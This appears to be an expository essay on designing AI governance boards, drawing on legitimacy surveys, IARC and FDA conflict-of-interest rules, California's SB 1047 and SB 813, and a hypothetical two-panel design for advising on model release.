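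Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, examined what happens when one side outnumbers the other. They surveyed 9,357 people in Britain, the United States and Germany about invented decisions on tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and limits on sugar in drinks. Respondents learned which groups a parliament had invited to give evidence and rated the legitimacy of the process on a five-point scale. Compared with equal numbers from both sides, ratings fell by:

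- 0.33 points when environmental or consumer groups outnumbered business groups;
- 0.49 points when business groups outnumbered them;
- 0.95 points when parliament invited neither.

Ratings did not recover when the decision satisfied the outnumbered side. They fell by a further 0.13 points when business groups dominated and the decision pleased only those groups. People objected more to business dominance if they thought business groups were richer and less representative of society. Those who saw little difference between the two sides hardly minded which one dominated.

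Respondents also gave higher ratings when they liked the decision, by about 0.16 points for each step on a five-point scale of support. Strong supporters and strong opponents therefore differed by about 0.65 points, less than the difference between inviting both sides equally and inviting neither. That is encouraging for balanced procedures, but Rasmussen and Reher measured whether people thought the process was legitimate, and an opponent could approve of the process and still resist the result. They mention experiments by Terwel and colleagues that come closer to testing acceptance of the result. Students were more willing to accept decisions about carbon capture when environmental and industry groups had an equal voice in a fictional advisory body than when one side dominated.

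The most direct test of whether people will accept a decision they dislike is a survey on EU pesticide rules of 9,022 people in six countries, described in AISSR's *The case of EU Pesticides Regulation* (2021). Respondents first chose between packages of reforms. The researchers then asked whether they would accept a decision on the weedkiller glyphosate that went against their wishes if it came from a procedure they supported. *Governance reforms and public acceptance of regulatory decisions* (Jensen, 2023) reports that a favoured procedure made respondents more willing to accept such a decision.

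Differences in what respondents were asked may explain why this result seems to conflict with the Belgian one. Respondents in the pesticide survey thought about procedures and then answered questions about accepting an unwelcome decision, while the Belgian respondents simply read an article. Promising to accept a hypothetical defeat is also easier than accepting a real one. The reform packages covered matters such as sources of evidence and monitoring after approval, so their effect can't be attributed to who had a seat.

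The Belgian and three-country experiments also did not compare an interest-balanced board with a panel of screened experts. They show only that people prefer balanced groups to lopsided ones or none. *Citizens perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies* offers some support for the impartial design, concluding that an agency with a bad reputation can limit the loss of legitimacy by emphasising the scientific basis of its policies. An AI board might benefit in the same way, regardless of the quality of its science.

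### Lay members and citizens' panels

Lay members, who are neither experts nor spokespeople, offer a different kind of legitimacy. US research ethics boards have long reserved seats for them. Federal rules require each board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. The same person can meet both requirements, so a board may have only one outsider.

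Sohini Sengupta and Bernard Lo interviewed such members for a 2003 study, and some described feeling intimidated or disrespected by their colleagues. A lone outsider on an AI board might feel the same when engineers discuss test scores. Some theorists of representation recommend a "critical mass" of each perspective, and Brown thinks a skilled chair could stop experts from dominating. He adds that most experts are laypeople outside their own speciality, so a board with several disciplines has to use plain language anyway.

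Citizens' panels consist entirely of lay members, usually chosen by lot, so no member is a lone outsider. Brown describes them in *Citizen Panels and the Concept of Representation* as temporary advisory bodies that discuss a technical question with help from experts. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU's Council, it convened 60 randomly selected residents to advise on Europe's approach to AI. Such a panel is better suited to judging how much risk the public should accept than whether a safeguard works.

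Selection by lot doesn't guarantee a representative panel, because many people decline the invitation. If half the population is worried about AI, and 10 per cent of worried people accept but only 5 per cent of the rest do, two-thirds of the panel will be worried. *Mini publics, lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs*, an experiment with 1,308 people, found that involving a citizens' panel could substantially raise the perceived legitimacy of a decision process. Even small biases in the panel's membership greatly reduced this benefit, and larger ones could eliminate it. Organisers could balance the panel by attitudes to AI as well as by age and region, but they would have to ask about those attitudes before choosing members.

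The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that citizens' panels may reduce democratic legitimacy instead of increasing it, an argument Goldberg discusses in *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative*. The participants change their minds after days of expert briefings that nobody else has heard. Everyone else would then have to defer to people they did not elect and may no longer agree with. The objection is strongest against a panel whose decisions are binding, and much weaker if the panel only publishes its reasons for others to judge.

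### Whom people want to govern AI

Surveys about AI have asked about regulation more broadly. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Respondents preferred government authority to self-regulation by technology companies by only about 3 percentage points. Their preference for safety over innovation was about four times as large.

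The preference for government also varied by country. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States favoured government, those in Brazil slightly favoured the companies, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Respondents in five countries preferred international to national regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans were undecided. People in China and the United States, the two countries that lead in AI, might therefore be less willing to accept a UN body.

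These results concern who should have authority over AI, so they can't settle who should sit on a board. A respondent who chose government might have imagined independent scientists, elected politicians or civil servants, rather than a board dominated by company chief executives, like the one the US Department of Homeland Security had.

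## How can a board use both interested and impartial members?

Members of a board supply evidence, discuss it, draft conclusions and vote. A board can let interested people do some of these jobs and keep the rest for members with no stake. It can also put the two groups in separate bodies, or a legislature can reserve seats for each group. These arrangements prevent different failures, and all have drawbacks.

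### A voice without a vote

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes experts to judge whether chemicals, viruses, occupations and other exposures can cause cancer. Under the rules in IARC (2019), the Working Group that reaches the verdict consists of people without conflicts of interest. If the group needs the knowledge of an expert who has a conflict, that expert can attend as an Invited Specialist.

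| Role | Discussion | Drafting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invited Specialist | Yes | Only on how people are exposed to the substance | No |
| Health agency representative | When the chair allows | No | No |
| Observer | When the chair allows | No | No |

A chemist who works for a pesticide maker could explain how farmers use its product and write that part of the report, but she could not write about tumours or help decide the verdict. The group gets her knowledge without giving her a vote. But she may still persuade the people who decide, and if they misread a study she knows well, she can't correct the text herself.

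Observers may come from companies or campaign groups, and IARC restricts them more tightly. IARC's current guidelines forbid them to speak while the group is reaching its verdict, or even to sit with the experts at lunch. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, complains that IARC limits experts from outside universities and research institutes to observer status, apparently because it assumes they all have conflicts. The council's members sell products that IARC reviews, but the complaint has some merit, because a company's own safety staff may be the first to know that a product is dangerous.

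IARC also uses a narrow form of recusal. A scientist may serve on the group that reviews her own study, but someone who had no part in the study must write or check its summary and lead the discussion of it. An AI board could likewise let a researcher judge a model but have someone else lead the discussion of any safety test she invented. This would keep more experts on the board than barring them would, though her colleagues may be reluctant to criticise the test in front of her.

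An AI board could not rely on public evidence as IARC does, because developers keep many of their test results confidential. But it could adopt IARC's rule that when a company makes an unpublished study public for a review, reviewers may use it only if they have enough information to check whether the company reported its results selectively.

### The FDA's industry members

Industry members of the FDA's drug committees can join the discussion more freely than IARC's observers can. A 1997 law required new committees to include a representative of drug manufacturers. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committees*, the agency also decided to add non-voting industry members to its existing drug committees.

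Under the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, this member represents the whole industry and may not argue her own company's position. If a case affects her employer, she must tell the committee but can stay for the discussion. She may vote only on procedural matters such as meeting dates, and she must avoid "unseemly advocacy". The FDA exempts her from the criminal conflict-of-interest law for interests she shares with the industry because, according to LegalFix's *Section 14.84*, she is there to represent those interests and is a nonvoting member.

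In April 2025 the FDA's new commissioner, Martin Makary, announced that it would stop company employees from serving on its committees wherever the law allowed. In the announcement he called their membership "a cozy relationship" and said that the scientific evaluation of new products should be independent. Employees could still attend meetings and present their views, and the agency could make rare exceptions for expertise it could not find elsewhere. BioPharma Dive reported that Makary said patients and family caregivers would replace the industry members where possible.

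BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’* quotes two sceptics of the ban. Genevieve Kanter pointed out that the industry members did not vote, and that the ties of the scientists who did were a harder problem. She added that industry members could warn a committee about manufacturing or supply problems, which a drug's own maker usually can't raise unless someone asks. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, also thought the industry members' perspective was useful but conceded that their presence looked "jarring".

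A vote matters most when a committee is split. FDA's *Advisory Committee; Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee; Renewal* (2026) records that in May 2025 the cancer drug committee voted 5 to 4 against a bladder cancer treatment. One more vote in favour would have produced a tie, but an industry member could not have cast it. That member could still have changed somebody's mind. Kanter and Mankowitz quote the FDA's view that members have their main impact by contributing to the discussion.

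The replacements may have ties to industry too. Kanter and Mankowitz found that 38 per cent of drug committee meetings between 2013 and 2022 included a patient or consumer representative who was active in an advocacy group with pharmaceutical funding. At 11 per cent of meetings, the group had received money from the maker of the drug under review. The committees often did not disclose these links, and the representatives' votes can decide a close result. The FDA may therefore be replacing nonvoting members whose ties were obvious with voting members whose ties are less obvious. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected anyone's decision.

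The cancer drug committee's 2026 terms exclude current employees of regulated companies unless a statute requires an industry representative. Even then, the commissioner decides case by case whether to invite the representative. In September, FDA (2026) began a national search for voting experts and consumer representatives. It wanted consumer candidates with links to consumer or community organisations, but did not mention in the announcement who funds those organisations.

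### Separate bodies for experts and interests

An appointing authority can keep interested people further from the decision by giving them a separate body, as the EU does with its Advisory Forum. Before the UN created its scientific panel on AI, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a more elaborate version, with a committee of 15 to 20 experts who had no current ties to industry or government, though former employees could join. An industry council and a civil society council would each meet at least three times a year and comment on drafts. Working groups of 15 to 20 specialists would prepare the material, and each could include up to three people with ties to industry or civil society.

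The proposal would let companies regularly share what they know without letting them write the main report. But the industry council could add a footnote only if its members agreed unanimously, so any company could block a footnote that would hurt it. The council would therefore be most likely to publish views that suited every company. Readers have good reason to be wary of such views when the subject is regulation of the whole industry, although they would at least know the source.

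Governments would have more power than either council. A separate council of 40 states would approve the experts and the final report. Two-thirds of its members could change the experts' wording, so 27 governments could rewrite a finding about risk. Morse and colleagues argue that governments would pay more attention to a report they had approved. The UN did the opposite on both points. Its panel includes company employees and doesn't need governments' approval for its findings.

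### California's Board of Frontier Models

A legislature can also write the mixture of members into law. In 2024 California's legislature passed *SB 1047*, a bill on the most advanced AI models that would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A state agency would have needed the board's approval for its regulations on which models the law covered and how auditors should check them, and for its guidance on preventing catastrophic harm. The board would not have decided on individual models.

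| Seat | Who would have chosen the member | What the member might have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source community | Governor, with Senate confirmation | How rules affect people who share and adapt models freely |
| AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation | What the rules would cost and whether companies could follow them |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation | Whether a model's help would matter to an attacker |
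| AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation | How models fail and whether tests detect it |
| Cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation | How an attack could affect power or water supplies |
| Two academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly | A check on technical claims |
| Two members with no stated qualifications | Senate Rules Committee | Whatever the committee thought was missing |

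Some of these seats would suit an interest-balanced board, but the rules on conflicts suited an impartial one. Members could not take instructions from anyone or have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. The industry member therefore could not have worked for a leading developer while on the board, and a former employee would have had to sell her shares. In Brown's terms, she would have brought the industry's perspective but not its interest.

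Workers and consumers had no seats on the board. The same bill did include union representatives and consumer advocates on a 14-member body that would plan a public computing service. Its drafters evidently thought these groups had a stake in access to AI, but gave them no reserved say on its safety.

The section of the bill that created the board set no voting rule, but under a simple majority five votes would have been enough. If the open-source and industry members had opposed a strict regulation and the three experts on weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity had supported it, the four members chosen by the legislature would have decided the outcome. Supporters would have needed two of those four votes, and opponents three.

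The answer changes if members are counted by who appoints them. The governor would have chosen five of the nine members and could have dismissed any of the five at will. The agency that wrote the regulations was also part of his administration. A determined governor could have had the agency write a weak regulation and his appointees approve it. The Senate could have rejected his nominees but could not have stopped him from dismissing members who disobeyed.

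### What later laws changed

One version of another California bill, SB 813, came closer to balancing interests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a seven-member commission that would have written standards for auditing AI. Its members would have been one person from a large AI business, one from a small AI business, one representing civil society, one representing workers, an academic who studied AI safety, the attorney general and the head of the state accountancy board. If the two business members disagreed with the members for workers and civil society, either pair would have needed two of the remaining three votes. Britain's Low Pay Commission works on the same principle.

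The bill at first had the governor appoint five of the seven members. Encode, an advocacy group, objected, and the bill's author agreed to give the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and all the other fields that use AI.

The final law, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*), gave the task to a state agency instead. According to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, the agency will run a voluntary scheme and convene working groups to hear from stakeholders. Working groups can draw on far more specialists than a small commission, but they can't outvote the agency.

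Texas has a purely advisory council that reserves no seats for particular interests. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, the governor appoints three of the council's seven members, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the house appoint two each, so none of them can choose a majority. Members must know about a relevant subject such as AI, privacy or public policy. One of the council's tasks is to look for regulatory capture, including undue influence by technology companies. Yet the chapter that creates the council sets no conflict-of-interest rule for the council's members.

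### Voting rules and published dissents

A board can also limit the influence of interested members through its voting rules. If three of nine members come from AI companies, they need two allies to win a simple majority. If the board requires two-thirds, or six votes, they need three allies to pass a proposal but only one to block it, because the other five members can't reach six.

A supermajority requirement therefore favours whatever happens when a vote fails. If a board needs six votes to declare a model's safety evidence adequate, disagreement counts against release, but if it needs six votes to issue a warning, disagreement prevents the warning. A cap on company seats protects the board much less in the second case, since three company members and one ally can block a warning.

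Published dissents reveal disagreements that a consensus would hide. Morse and colleagues want reports to include all credible positions. IARC aims for broad but not necessarily unanimous agreement, and doesn't release its drafts because it thinks they could mislead people about the group's final conclusions. However, publishing dissents may lead members to write for supporters outside the board, as some arbitrators may do to attract future appointments. A board could publish the reasons without the names, but then nobody could check how a member with a financial tie had voted.

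### A board to advise on releasing a model

Suppose a government wants advice on whether a company's safety evidence supports the release of a new frontier model. The advice has to answer two questions: how likely the model is to cause harm, and how much risk the public should accept. IARC similarly identifies causes of cancer and leaves governments to decide what to do about them. The hypothetical design below gives each question to a separate panel, and both panels are only advisory.

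An evidence panel of nine experts estimates the risk. None of them works for an AI developer, advises one or owns shares in one. The company's engineers, its competitors and outside critics can submit evidence and answer questions, but they leave before the experts make their estimates. The company must list every safety test it ran, including those it abandoned, so that the panel can look for selective reporting. The experts write down their estimates separately before they discuss them, and may revise them afterwards.

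A nine-member risk panel sets the limits. Three members represent companies that build or use AI, three represent groups that could suffer harm, such as workers, patients and the operators of power grids, and three are lay members whom officials choose by lot. The panel can't change the experts' estimates. It sets the limits once a year, before anyone knows which models will come close to them, so it is harder for a company's representative to tailor a limit to her company's product.

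Setting limits in advance also saves time. IARC announces its reviews about a year before the meeting, which lasts about eight days, but the US government gets access to new models for at most 30 days before release. Only the evidence panel would have to meet during those 30 days.

Suppose the risk panel will accept at most a 10 in 10,000 chance per year that a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. The nine experts' estimates, also per 10,000, are 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 8, 12, 15 and 40. The middle estimate is 5, well below the limit, but the average is 10.4, just above it, because one expert estimated 40.

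The advice therefore depends on how the board combines the estimates, which is partly a choice about how much weight to give a worried minority. The risk panel should make that choice in advance too. If the panel required seven of the nine estimates to be below the limit, the board would advise against release, because only six are. The board would publish all nine estimates with the reasons for them.

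The two questions also overlap at the start, because somebody has to decide which harms to estimate. The risk panel could draw up the list and let the experts add dangers it missed.

### Testing the design

Some people a model could harm will have no seat on the board. For example, the model's safeguards might work in English but fail in Hausa, a West African language that no member speaks. IARC invites outsiders to send data before its meetings. If the evidence panel did the same and had to answer every serious submission, a Nigerian researcher could report the problem, but she would need to know about the review and have access to the model. People not yet born can't submit anything, though the risk panel could set stricter limits for permanent harms.

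An interest could also have more influence than its number of seats would give it. If an AI developer paid much of a patients' group's budget, the companies might in practice have four votes on the risk panel and need only one lay member for a majority. The board could prevent this by counting members by their organisations' main donors as well as by their employers, and replacing anyone who took the companies' total above three. It should apply the same test where one foundation funds several of the companies' opponents. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the federal FRONTIER Act would have GAO report every year on whether AI auditors remained independent of the industry. A similar outside check would suit this board.

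Companies could also overwhelm the evidence panel with documents. The FDA expects its cancer drug committee to cost only $286,942 a year, but the agency's own reviewers examine the company's data first. The AI panel would need similar help from a government testing office or its own staff, which would cost far more than the members' meetings.

A hostile appointing authority might choose allies, leave seats empty or stop sending models for review. To avoid the weakness in SB 1047, no official should appoint more than three members of either panel, and members should have protected terms. If an official left a seat empty for 60 days, an outside nominating body could fill it. The board would also need a legal right to start reviews, get access to models and publish its advice. Even then, a legislature could cut the board's budget, and the government could ignore its advice.

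Finally, the authority might find only five experts without ties for the evidence panel's nine seats. In the earlier voting example, nine impartial members who were each right with probability 0.7 stopped an unsafe model with probability 0.90. Five such experts alone would advise against one with probability 0.84. If the authority filled the other four seats with people who always favoured release, that probability would fall to 0.17, because all five impartial experts would have to agree. Even if each of the four had an even chance of judging correctly, the probability would be only 0.76.

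On these assumptions, the panel would do better to leave the seats empty and hear from the four as specialists. If a panel of five lacked an important skill, such as knowledge of biological weapons, the authority could relax its rules for an expert who once worked for an AI developer, or whose university has a grant from one that isn't under review, before accepting anyone with a current salary or shares.
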